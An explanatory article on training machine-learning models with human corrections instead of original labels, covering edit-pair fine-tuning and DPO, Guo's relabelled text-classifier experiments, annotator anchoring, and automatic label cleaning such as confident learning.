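# Training models on human corrections instead of original labels

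## What a correction is and how a model can be trained on it

Training on human corrections means improving a machine-learning model with the changes people make to something that already exists, such as a label in a dataset, a paragraph drafted by a language model, or the movement of a robot arm. The usual alternative is to train on labels that people produce from scratch. A person reads an input, such as a product review, and supplies the target, such as the word "negative". Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs for such inputs resemble the targets. Corrections have become plentiful because many people now edit text that a model drafted. Translators repair machine translations, doctors rewrite drafted notes, and office workers fix emails before sending them. It is hard to determine whether corrections improve a model more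 than fresh labels would, because the two differ in several ways at once.

An original label is the target $y$ that a person wrote or chose for an input $x$ without correcting a model's output. For text, it is also called a reference. A correction has three parts: the input $x$, the earlier version $y_{\text{old}}$ and the corrected version $y_{\text{new}}$. Without $y_{\text{old}}$, a correction has the same form as an ordinary labelled example, but somebody picked that input for correction, and $y_{\text{new}}$ may keep traces of $y_{\text{old}}$.

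### Correcting a label and correcting an output

In a label correction, $y_{\text{old}}$ is a wrong label in a dataset. Such errors are called label noise, and repairing them is a data-centric method, meaning that it improves the data and leaves the model's design unchanged. *Learning From How Humans Correct* (Guo, 2021) describes a simple way to find labels that may be wrong. A classifier is trained on the dataset and run on the same data, and every example where its prediction differs from the label goes back to human labellers. The labellers see both the prediction and the label, then decide for themselves. They may well keep the old label, since a disagreement can also be the model's mistake.

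In an output correction, $y_{\text{old}}$ is something the model produced. With text, $y_{\text{old}}$ is a draft, and the draft and its edited version form an edit pair. Translators call this work post-editing. In robotics, the output is a motion, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) defines correction feedback as a person intervening while the robot carries out a task to modify what the robot is doing.

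The distinction matters for training because a draft is a sample of the model's own behaviour, and lowering its probability changes what the model does. A wrong label in a dataset is usually a human error. Under Guo's rule, it is always a label that the model did not predict, so making it even less likely may help little.

### Four ways to use one edit

Suppose an office worker asks a model to tell the team that Monday's meeting starts at 3 pm in room 12. The model drafts, "The Monday meeting is at 2 pm in room 12." The worker changes "2" to "3" and sends it. A colleague writing the message from scratch might have written, "Monday's meeting has moved to 3 pm, room 12." Both human versions are correct, but the edited one shares nine of its ten words with the draft.

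The simplest use of the edit is supervised fine-tuning on the edited version. Supervised fine-tuning is further training that raises the probability of a given target for each input. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

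Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives target $y$ after input $x$, $D$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. For a correction, $y$ is $y_{\text{new}}$. A language model produces text one token (a word or word-piece) at a time, so $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum with one term per token, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives "3" a probability of 0.2 and each of the nine other words 0.9. The loss is then $-\ln 0.2 - 9 \ln 0.9 \approx 2.56$, and the word "3" accounts for 63 percent of it. The changed word can therefore account for most of the loss even though this method never uses the draft.

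The edit pair can also serve as a preference: the worker evidently liked the edited version better. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, give the reason for wanting this. Users often improve a draft only partly, so the edited version may be a poor thing to imitate and yet still be better than the draft. The standard method for learning from such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model. With the edited version as the preferred output and the draft as the rejected one, the loss is

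$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{new}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{new}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{old}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{old}} \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The average is now over triples of input, edited version and draft. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model before this training, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely a text has become since then. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. In practice it is often between 0.03 and 0.1, according to Pan and colleagues.

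At the start, both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If training doubles the probability of "3", halves that of "2" and changes nothing else, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket after $\sigma$ is about 0.14 and the loss drops to 0.626. The five words before the change cancel exactly because they are the same in both texts. The four words after it cancel only roughly because they follow a different word. If the colleague's fresh message were used instead of the edited version, almost no terms would cancel, and the model could lower the loss by learning to write "Monday's meeting" instead of "The Monday meeting".

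The formula constrains only the probabilities of the two texts relative to each other. The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, has one term that pushes the preferred text's probability up and another that pushes the rejected text's probability down. Rafailov and colleagues show that both terms grow when the model ranks the two texts in the wrong order. Even so, the preferred text's probability may rise alone, rise together with the rejected text's, or fall while the rejected text's falls further, as D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024).

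A third option uses a single text as the target but gives each token $y_t$ its own weight $w_t$. The loss becomes $-\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$. In the example, "3" might get a weight of 3 and every other word a weight of 1. The weights can also be applied to the draft. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), people marked the wrong words in machine translations. Acceptable words got a weight of 0.5 and wrong ones −0.5, so training made the wrong ones less likely. Finally, the size of the edit, which is one word in ten in the example, can serve as a penalty that the model is trained to reduce in future drafts.

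### Where a gain can come from

Training on corrections can improve a model for three reasons: the targets are cleaner, they cover cases the model gets wrong, and the model can learn from the difference between the original and corrected versions. These often occur together, but they have different implications for whoever pays for the data.

The most ordinary benefit of corrections is cleaner targets. If $y_{\text{new}}$ is more accurate than the label it replaced, the model learns from a better example, though a careful person writing from scratch could have supplied the same benefit. The effect can be large. Pan and colleagues built preference datasets from answers that a separate model had scored for quality, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model on each. When the quality gap within pairs was held roughly constant, better preferred answers raised the model's win rate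 by 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers.

A correction can still be a poor training target, though. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to clinical documentation, cautions against assuming that every clinician's edit is suitable. Editors also fix parts of a draft and leave the rest as it was. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues measured this in *StalePO* (2026), using about 24,000 English-to-Hindi post-edits of an older translation system's output. The edited version was closer to the old draft in 55 percent of cases and closer to a newer model's output in 24 percent. An awkward draft therefore tends to leave some awkward wording in the training target.

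Placement means which inputs, and which points within an output, receive human attention. A new label for an input that the model already handles well changes little, because the loss on it is already close to zero. Corrections are concentrated where something went wrong. This is particularly important in robot control, where small errors compound and carry the robot into situations that ordinary demonstrations never contain. Some evidence exists for text too, though it doesn't come from edits. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10 percent of data whose rejected answers came from the model being trained, the model's win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 percent. With poorer preferred answers, the same change raised it only from 25.8 to 27.7 percent, so good placement did not make up for the poorer targets.

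This advantage also fades over time, because a newer model may not make the mistakes its predecessor made. Dhaipule and colleagues used DPO to train a newer, much stronger model on post-edits of the older system's drafts, and the share of its Hindi translations that passed all their quality checks did not measurably change. An objective they designed for such outdated edits raised that share by 14.9 percentage points, so the edits still held information that plain DPO had not extracted.

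Contrast is the only one of the three that needs $y_{\text{old}}$ during training, and the evidence on whether $y_{\text{old}}$ helps is mixed. When Pan and colleagues kept the preferred answers the same and replaced the rejected ones with worse ones, the win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. They also argue mathematically that DPO with fixed preferred answers and rejected answers from the current model is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. But their derivation assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent, and an edited answer depends on its draft. Their experiment also varied how much worse the rejected answer was, whereas edit pairs are distinctive because the two answers differ in little besides the correction.

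D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested that property directly, using a stronger AI model in place of the human editor. They took drafts from the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 32,000 prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo produce two sets of answers, one by lightly revising the drafts and the other by writing fresh answers. They then trained the small model on each set and measured its change in score on a benchmark of hard questions with known answers, averaged over all the saved stages of training. With supervised fine-tuning, the fresh answers raised the score by 2.7 points and the revisions by 0.9. With DPO, the revisions raised it by 2.8 points, while the fresh answers lowered it by 4.4. On an earlier version of the benchmark, DPO lowered the score with both sets, but by much less with the revisions (−1.7 against −6.9). An edited text can therefore be a worse example to copy than a fresh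 one and still make a better pair with the draft. The experiment cannot show how far this carries over to human editors, whose changes depend on their moods, their deadlines and what bothers them.

Experiments can separate some of the three sources. Comparing a model fine-tuned on the edited versions alone with one trained on the full edit pairs gives an estimate of the contribution of the contrast, although the training objective also changes. To estimate the contribution of placement, researchers can compare relabeling suspected errors with relabeling a random sample of the same size.

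### What a fair comparison requires

To measure what corrections add over original labels, a study needs both kinds of data for the same inputs. Otherwise, the corrected set may contain harder or more useful examples. Using the same inputs deliberately removes any benefit that comes from which inputs get corrected. To credit corrections with that benefit, a study should let both methods draw inputs from the same pool and report the result separately.

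A fair comparison also needs the same model, the same starting point and equally careful tuning. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose preferred answers deserve 8 out of 10. Training towards those answers may harm a model that already writes answers worth 9, but it would improve a weaker model.

A fair comparison between training on corrections and training on original labels must match human effort in hours or money, not the number of examples, because correcting is not always quicker than starting afresh. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes, some of them with suggestions from a language model. In the main comparison, people without suggestions took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, and those with GPT-4's suggestions took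 66 to 79. An extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference, but there was no sign that the suggestions saved time.

The last condition is that the corrections must not have shaped the test set, because this can inflate the model's score. In the same experiment, GPT-4 reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.47 against labels from unaided people, but the same answers scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

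The same problem arises in translation, where edited drafts often serve as references. When Dhaipule and colleagues fine-tuned their model on post-edits and scored it against other post-edits, its BLEU score, which counts overlapping word sequences, rose by 8.4 points, while the share of translations that passed all quality checks rose by 1.8 points. Their own objective raised that share by 14.9 points but left the BLEU score slightly lower than before fine-tuning. The quality checks relied on a language model as judge, but professional translators who reviewed a subset found a gain of similar size. A safer test uses references that people wrote without seeing any model's output, or judgments by people who do not know which system produced which text.

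Many studies lack at least one of these conditions, most often because the edits come from ordinary work and nobody has paid a second group of people to write new labels for the same inputs.

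## A text classifier retrained on 300,000 relabelled examples

Tong Guo's *Learning From How Humans Correct* is a large and simple case of label correction. Guo was building a text classifier for a commercial application and found that many of the training labels were wrong, so labellers rechecked the suspicious ones. Guo then trained three models in sequence and compared them to measure separately the value of cleaner labels and of a step Guo calls learning the correction. The first version of the paper dates from January 2021 and the latest from October 2026.

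### Three models

The dataset held 2,040,000 labelled texts, including a test set of 40,000. Guo trained Model-A on the original labels. Model-A is a version of BERT, a pretrained language model that researchers often adapt to classification. Across the whole dataset, Model-A's prediction differed from the human label on 300,000 texts, or 14.7 percent. These texts went back to the labellers, who saw both the human label and the prediction.

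Model-B learned from the corrected labels. Model-C learned from the same labels, but its input included Model-A's prediction as well as the text, so using Model-C on a new text requires running Model-A first. Model-C never receives the old human label, which a new text would not have, so the only correction it can learn from is the difference between Model-A's prediction and the corrected label.

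| Model | Training labels | Input | Test accuracy | Human-judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-A | original | text | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| Model-B | corrected | text | 91.7% | 97.2% |
| Model-C | corrected | text and Model-A's prediction | 92.5% | 97.7% |

Test accuracy is the share of test texts on which the model's answer matches the stored label. For the last column, people judged the models' answers on 5,000 texts.

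In a follow-up paper, *The Re-Label Method For Data-Centric Machine Learning*, Guo (2023) uses a small example to explain why relabelling should help. Two of three very similar texts are labelled A, and the third is labelled B. A model trained on them will probably predict A for all three, so the text labelled B comes up for review. If nobody corrects its label, the model is likely to misclassify a new text that resembles it more than the other two.

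### What the cleaner labels contributed

Model-B scored 8.4 points higher than Model-A on the test set, and Model-C scored another 0.8 points higher. In the human judgements, the corresponding gains were 9.2 and 0.5 points. By either measure, more than nine tenths of the improvement came with the corrected labels. Model-B had no access to the original labels, so it could not learn from the differences between the old and new ones.

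Better training may not explain all of the 8.4 points, though. Guo also applied the disagreement rule to the test set, so labellers corrected some of the test labels. An unchanged classifier can score higher against corrected labels. Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) measured this effect in *TACRED Revisited*, using TACRED, a public dataset of sentences labelled with the relation between two things they mention, such as a company and its subsidiary. Trained annotators rechecked the test labels that at least half of 49 existing models had failed to predict, plus a control group, and changed about half of the labels in the first group. The models' average F1 score rose from 62.1 to 70.1 percent without any retraining.

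It is also unclear which answer key Guo used for the 83.3 percent. Model-A disagreed with the original label on 5,880 of the 40,000 test texts, so it matched 85.3 percent of the original key. It must have matched at least as much of the corrected key, because the labels it already matched didn't change, and the others either changed to Model-A's answer or still differed from it. The reported score is therefore too low for either key. Perhaps the copy of Model-A that searched for errors had also trained on the test texts, and Guo scored another copy that had not. Without knowing which key Guo used, it is impossible to say how much of the 8.4 points comes from the corrected key.

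The human judgements are stronger evidence that the classifier improved, because they do not depend on stored labels. The rise from 88.0 to 97.2 percent is about 18 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

Some of that improvement may come from clearer rules. Guo credits part of the gain to the labelling team's growing understanding of the task, and recommends that its leader summarise the corrected rules after each round. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much new rules can change labels. The team works at the language-learning company Duolingo, which tags short sentences with labels such as "adult", "male" or "vegetarian" so that they suit the character who speaks them. The team rewrote its broad guidelines and relabelled a sample that over-represented sentences where a model disagreed with the old labels. For the tags "male" and "female",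 old and new labels agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian, but barely more often than chance in English and Chinese. The main cause was a decision that mentioning a wife or husband does not reveal the speaker's gender. Under the new rules, "My wife is smart" marks the speaker as an adult but no longer as a man. The old labels were not ordinary slips, and a second team could have produced the new labels from the new rules without seeing the old labels.

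None of Guo's three models was trained on a relabelled random sample, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the choice of texts contributed. The choice probably contributed a lot, because a random sample of 300,000 texts would have contained only about 44,000 of the disputed ones.

### The extra 0.8 points

Model-A derives its prediction $a$ from the text $x$ alone. For any label $y$ that depends only on the text, this means

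$$P(y \mid x, a) = P(y \mid x).$$

The prediction $a$ contains only information already in the text, so a perfect classifier with unlimited training data would gain nothing from it. Real classifiers can still benefit because $a$ condenses what another model extracted from the same text. Engineers often combine models for this reason, without any human corrections.

Guo's comparison cannot rule out the possibility that the 0.8-point gain came from combining models. Ruling this out would require a fourth model, trained on the original labels with Model-A's prediction as an extra input. If that model beat Model-A by a similar margin, combining models would explain the gain. If it did not, Guo's explanation would be more plausible.

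Anchoring, the tendency to favour an answer one has already seen, could also produce the gap. Relabellers saw Model-A's prediction, and their decisions were used in the test labels. When an unsure relabeller accepts that prediction, Model-C can match the resulting label by copying, because it receives the same prediction as an input. Model-B can match the label only by inferring Model-A's prediction from the text. Training also rewards Model-C for copying, since Model-A's prediction equals the final label for at least 85 percent of the dataset.

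Even a small anchoring effect could account for the whole difference. A gap of 0.8 points on 40,000 texts is 320 texts, or 5.4 percent of the 5,880 test texts that came up for review. Anchoring would explain the gap if it moved that many labels towards Model-A's answer and Model-C matched them where Model-B did not.

Anchoring has been much stronger than that in experiments designed to detect it. In the theme-tagging study by Schroeder and colleagues, 40 percent of the labels that a majority of unaided people chose were also among GPT-4's suggestions. When people saw the suggestions, the overlap was between 81 and 87 percent, whether or not the screen labelled the suggestions as AI-generated. The number of excerpts tagged with one theme, about basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

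Theme tagging is subjective, and those annotators were crowdworkers. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) had students with months of training mark the grammatical structure of 360 English sentences, a task with detailed rules. The students made one answer key from scratch and two others by correcting the output of automatic parsers, with a different parser for each key. The two parsers were almost equally good when scored against the key made from scratch, with 82.3 and 82.1 percent of words fully correct. Against the key made by correcting the first parser's output, the first parser scored 89.2 percent and the second only 84.9. The second parser had a similar advantage on the key made from its own output.

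The corrected keys were also worse. When a corrected key differed from the one made from scratch, judges who did not know which was which preferred the one made from scratch in 57 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. Anchoring can therefore damage both the training data and the measurement.

Guo's relabellers may have been less anchored than the students, because they saw two conflicting answers instead of a single proposed one. The old human label may have offset some of the influence of Model-A's prediction. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing alternatives might weaken anchoring. But two answers can distract people from a third that is better than both.

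The human judgements offer a partial check on the 0.8 points because Model-C cannot raise its score there merely by matching an anchored label in the key. The gain on this measure was 0.5 points. If the two models answered separate random samples of 5,000 texts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.972 \times 0.028 + 0.977 \times 0.023}{5000}} \approx 0.0032,$$

or 0.32 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1 points, so the difference could be chance.

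Model-B made 140 errors and Model-C 115. If both models answered the same 5,000 texts, the significance of that difference depends on how many texts exactly one of them got right. The difference passes the usual 5 percent threshold if there were no more than 161 such texts, for instance if Model-C was right on 93 texts that Model-B got wrong, and wrong on 68 that Model-B got right. Two models trained on the same labels probably share many of their errors, so a small real gain is plausible, but the accuracies alone are not enough to confirm it.

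Sampling error is much less of a concern on the 40,000 test texts, where the standard error is about 0.19 points. The 0.8-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to which texts happened to be in the test set, but it is unclear what the gap measures.

Two other studies avoided much of the problem. Alt and colleagues gave their annotators one alphabetical list of the old label, the models' predictions and other possible relations, without showing where each came from. Gao and colleagues revealed model outputs only after the main annotators had decided, and in doubtful cases kept the original annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Either precaution would have made Guo's relabelled test set easier to trust.

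### Errors on which the model and the label agree

Guo's rule sends a text for review only if Model-A's prediction differs from the label, which left 1,740,000 labels unexamined. The rule is good at finding inconsistent labels but poor at finding mistakes that people make consistently. Suppose labellers had wrongly given all three similar texts in the example the label B. Model-A would learn to predict B for them, its predictions would match the labels, and nobody would review the texts.

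Guo met this problem in a later project, *Improving Text Generation for Product Description by Label Error Correction* (2024). A smaller model trained on 300,000 product descriptions that ChatGPT had written from product titles produced usable descriptions 88.0 percent of the time. The disagreement rule, with people choosing between the model's description and the one in the dataset, raised this to 95.1 percent. The rule could not catch bad descriptions that were repeated across many similar products, because the model had learned to reproduce them. To find these, people checked a random sample, and for each bad description a search located the most similar ones in the training data, which were then deleted. This raised the usable share to 99.2 percent.

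Guo's way of running the rule probably also misses some inconsistent labels, because Model-A checked labels that it had trained on. A large model can memorise a wrong label and repeat it, in which case the error never comes up for review. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) calls the rule re-tagging and traces it to work by van Halteren in 2000. The paper describes the usual practice as cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into parts and check each part with a model trained on the others. Confident learning, a more recent method, also uses the model's predicted probabilities to find suspicious labels.

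Labels in the TACRED dataset were sometimes wrong even when most models agreed with them. Alt and colleagues included a control group of test examples for which at least 39 of their 49 models had predicted the original label. Annotators revised 8.9 percent of those labels, compared with 49.9 percent of the disputed ones. The control group deliberately over-represented rare relations, so 8.9 percent is not an estimate for the whole test set. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had every label in the dataset redone for *Re-TACRED* and concluded that 23.9 percent were wrong, whereas Alt and colleagues had changed about 6 percent of the test labels. Different labellers and procedures must account for part of that gap, but it is too wide to assume that a review of disputed labels finds nearly all the errors.

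Guo's classifier seems to have been less affected by this. Human judges accepted 97.2 percent of Model-B's answers, so widespread hidden errors are unlikely unless the judges misunderstood the task in the same way as the labellers.

### Repeated rounds and other tasks

In the follow-up, Guo repeats the procedure, using each new model to look for further errors. The third model reached 93.8 percent on stored labels and 97.5 percent in human judgements. Another round of ordinary relabelling raised the score on stored labels by 2.1 points, compared with 0.8 points from feeding in Model-A's prediction, but took more human work. The human-judged score rose by only 0.3 points.

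Guo's follow-up, *Automatic Label Error Correction* (2024), lists the original 83.3 and 91.7 percent as accuracy on a development set, which developers normally use to choose between models, whereas the first paper calls it a test set. In the follow-up, Guo replaces the relabellers with random choices between the old label and the model's prediction, trains a model on each resulting dataset, and keeps the dataset whose model has the highest development set accuracy. Guo concedes that this is certain to raise accuracy on the development set but "not necessarily the accuracy of the manual evaluation", and answers that the two had a linear relationship in the earlier work. The published figures do not fit a straight line: each extra point of development set accuracy came with 1.1 points in the manual evaluation between the first and second models, but 0.14 between the second and third.

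The follow-up also applies the rule to named-entity recognition, the task of finding phrases such as the names of people and places in a sentence. Guo treats each type of phrase as its own classification task. After one round of relabelling, the F1 score on the development set rose from 73.7 to 88.7 percent, and human-judged precision, the share of marked phrases that are right, rose from 86.0 to 97.0 percent. Precision doesn't account for phrases the model failed to mark, which matters because omissions are a common human error. The original Duolingo labels had precision above 90 percent for eight of the nine tags, but often missed about half of the cases where a tag belonged.

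Generated text will rarely match the stored target exactly, so Guo compares the two with a similarity score or, in practice, flags an example when they have no token in common. The labeller can then pick the better text. The share of usable outputs rose from 94.1 to 98.3 percent. Predicting clicks needs another approach because a click is a recorded event that a labeller can't overrule. For clicks, Guo drops examples where the prediction and the record are far apart, and cautions that a better offline score still needs testing with real users.

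Guo contrasts relabelling with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train language models to follow instructions. In RLHF, people assess a model's outputs, and their assessments train a separate reward model that scores new outputs. The original model, called the policy, then learns to produce outputs that score well. Relabelling has no reward model, because the human decision goes straight into the policy's training data. Guo regards the methods as compatible, since examples that people label during RLHF can join the main dataset and go through the same checks.

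Guo's procedure differs less from DPO, which also trains the policy directly on human choices and has no separate reward model. But Guo discards the rejected answer. When a labeller picks one of two product descriptions, Guo trains only on the chosen one, although the pair could be used as preference data.

### Evidence from other groups

No independent replication of Guo's three-model comparison appears to exist, and outsiders cannot check the relabelled test set because the data are private. *Automatic Label Error Correction* uses a public dataset of questions, but that paper is also Guo's and involves no human relabelling. The closest outside parallel to the 8.4 points comes from Stoica and colleagues, who found that several models' F1 scores improved by an average of 14.3 percent on the revised version of TACRED. People relabelled everything in that study, so the result is little evidence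 about reviewing only the disputed labels, and the test labels changed as well.

Gao and colleagues used disagreement to choose what to relabel, but instead of training a classifier on the result, they turned what they had learned into written rules that serve as both instructions for annotators and prompts for a language model. When they removed the detailed rules from the prompts, GPT-4.1's F1 score fell from 85.7 to 51.7 percent for the tag "meat-eater" and from 88.9 to 71.1 percent for "female", but rose slightly for "serious". A drop was to be expected because the test labels follow the same rules. In practice, tagging that used to take about two weeks of annotators' time now takes about three hours. The team prefers prompting with rules to fine-tuning because many of its tags have few positive examples in any one language, and because an expert can change a rule once for both annotators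 and models.

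## Human relabelling compared with automatic label cleaning

Guo used human corrections to improve a model. Software can also clean a dataset, at little cost beyond computing time, so a team that distrusts its labels has to decide whether human reviewers are worth paying for. This decision is part of data-centric AI, in which developers hold the model fixed and improve the data. MIT's lecture notes *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI* contrast this approach with how students usually learn AI, by looking for the best model for a clean dataset they are given. Outside the classroom, developers can also change the dataset.

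### What to do with a suspect label

Most cleaning methods start by scoring how likely each label is to be wrong. What to do with the suspects is a separate decision, as Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, point out. The options are easiest to see in the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly the model's output for input $x_i$ fits the label $y_i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that example. Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1. Dropping a suspect example sets its weight to 0, and down-weighting sets it somewhere in between. Automatic relabelling replaces $y_i$ with a model's prediction, and human relabelling replaces it with a person's answer.

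Dropping an example only requires knowing that its label is probably wrong, but replacing the label also requires knowing the correct label. With two classes, that is simply the other class, but with a hundred, it is much harder to determine. A person can use knowledge that the dataset lacks, whereas a model trained only on the dataset has to rely on the labels already in it.

The two methods also differ in what happens when a correct label is flagged as wrong. Automatic cleaning may drop the example, and difficult examples are especially likely to be flagged. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) argues that this loss is often acceptable, because a model can memorise a wrong label left in the data, while a large dataset usually contains other examples like the one dropped. If a person reviews the flagged examples instead, a false alarm wastes only the reviewer's time, though that time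 is the main expense of human relabelling.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a method for estimating how many labels in a dataset are wrong and which ones they are. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

The first step is to obtain out-of-sample probabilities through cross-validation, so that the model scoring an email has never seen its label. Suppose this gives the following results:

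| Label | Model's probability for that label, email by email |
|---|---|
| spam | 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.10 |
| normal | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 |

The second step sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average of its row:

$$t_{\text{spam}} = 0.70, \qquad t_{\text{normal}} = 0.60.$$

The third step is to build a matrix of given labels against likely labels. An email counts as likely spam if its probability of being spam is at least 0.70, and as likely normal if its probability of being normal is at least 0.60. If an example passes more than one threshold, it is assigned to the most probable class.

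| | Likely spam | Likely normal |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled spam | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled normal | 1 | 3 |

The last email in each row of probabilities is off the diagonal, which marks it as a probable error. The "normal" email with a probability of 0.40 is left out of the matrix because that probability is below the threshold for normal, and its 0.60 probability of being spam is below the threshold for spam. Guo's disagreement rule would have sent it for review because the model gives spam the higher probability. Separate thresholds help when a model is consistently more confident about one class, since a high average probability for that class raises its threshold.

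The method then scales up each row so that its total matches the number of emails with that label, which turns the 1 and 3 in the second row into 1.25 and 3.75. The off-diagonal cells now add up to 2.25 emails, an estimated error rate of 22.5 percent. The last step is ranking and pruning. One version removes every email in an off-diagonal cell. Another ranks the emails within each class by the probability of their given label and removes the lowest-ranked ones, up to the estimated number of errors. Here both remove the same two emails. The final model trains on the other eight, with weights of 1.31 for spam and 1.27 for normal to make up for the removed examples. Human reviewers can also use the same ranking to decide which emails to check first.

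The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. MIT's *Label Errors* (2024), another lecture from the same course, gives an example in which people labelled boars as pigs, but nobody labelled a keyboard as a pig. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the label errors exactly if this assumption holds and the model's mistakes meet some conditions. Real mistakes often break the assumption, because a boar in poor light is easier to mislabel than one in plain view.

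### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Developers can also alter training so that wrong labels do less damage, instead of cleaning the data first. The MIT lecture sums up this alternative as "change the loss". Many of these methods rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so wrongly labelled examples tend to have a high loss early in training. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side and each selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from. Other methods change the loss function or reweight examples using estimated error rates.

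Northcutt and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They changed 20 or 40 percent of the training labels, using four patterns of error, and tested on unaltered labels. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four patterns.

| Method | 20% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.2–79.2% | 57.3–60.8% |
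| Co-teaching | 80.6–81.4% | 58.1–62.9% |
| Modified loss (SCE) | 84.4–88.8% | 58.3–76.3% |
| Drop examples where prediction and label differ | 89.4–90.2% | 83.2–84.2% |
| Confident learning | 90.9–91.3% | 86.6–86.9% |

Most of the gain came from the plain disagreement rule with out-of-sample predictions, and the thresholds and counts added roughly 1 to 3 points. When 20 percent of the labels were wrong, about a third of the images that confident learning removed had correct labels. Accuracy still rose by at least 12 points, so losing good examples evidently did little harm here.

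The test suited confident learning, though, because the artificial errors depended only on the true class, as the method assumes. Northcutt and colleagues also report using co-teaching to train on the cleaned data, so the last row may reflect both approaches. Their experiment with Amazon reviews also suited confident learning, because they filled about a quarter of the training set with reviews the method had already flagged, in order to obtain enough errors. After 50 passes through a million training reviews, dropping the suspected errors raised accuracy from 84.4 to about 90 percent.

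Newer tolerant methods do better on real human mistakes. *Step-E* (2025) describes a procedure that gradually removes high-loss examples during training. On CIFAR-100N, a 100-class photograph dataset labelled by error-prone human annotators, the procedure beat ordinary training by more than seven points and came close to a model trained on clean labels. Perfect relabelling could at best supply those clean labels, so human reviewers could add little in such a case. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026) reports that adding automatic relabelling further improves a method that prunes data during training.

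Automatic relabelling leaves some errors behind even when most of its repairs are correct. In one test in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), the repairs had a precision of 95.4 percent, but the error rate after correction was still 9.9 percent.

### When people gained less than software

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) built *DataCLUE*, which they describe as the first benchmark for data-centric methods in language processing. Entrants may change the training and validation data however they like but must train a fixed model on it. In the published experiments, the model has to sort online shoppers' questions into 118 intents, such as asking which courier the seller uses.

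The dataset had 10,000 training and 2,000 validation examples. To introduce errors, Xu and colleagues gave 40 percent of the examples a new label, chosen either at random or from the five a model ranked most likely. As a result, more than a third of the training labels and a fifth of the validation labels may be wrong. They also paid a commercial annotation firm to relabel 2,000 examples with a required accuracy of 92 percent, which took ten hours and cost 700 yuan, or about $120. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare intents count as much as common ones.

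| Change to the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 72.78 |
| People relabel 2,000 random examples | 72.65 |
| People relabel 2,000 suspect examples | 74.06 |
| Drop the 100 most suspect examples | 73.32 |
| Models replace suspect labels | 75.40 |
| Add definitions of the labels, with 50 variations | 78.22 |
| Add definitions and drop suspect examples | 78.49 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that simple automatic strategies can beat expensive manual cleaning, and that human annotation helped less than they had expected. Even averaged over five runs, the scores vary somewhat erratically. Dropping 100, 500 and 1,000 examples gave scores of 73.32, 72.52 and 73.29 respectively, so differences of half a point mean little.

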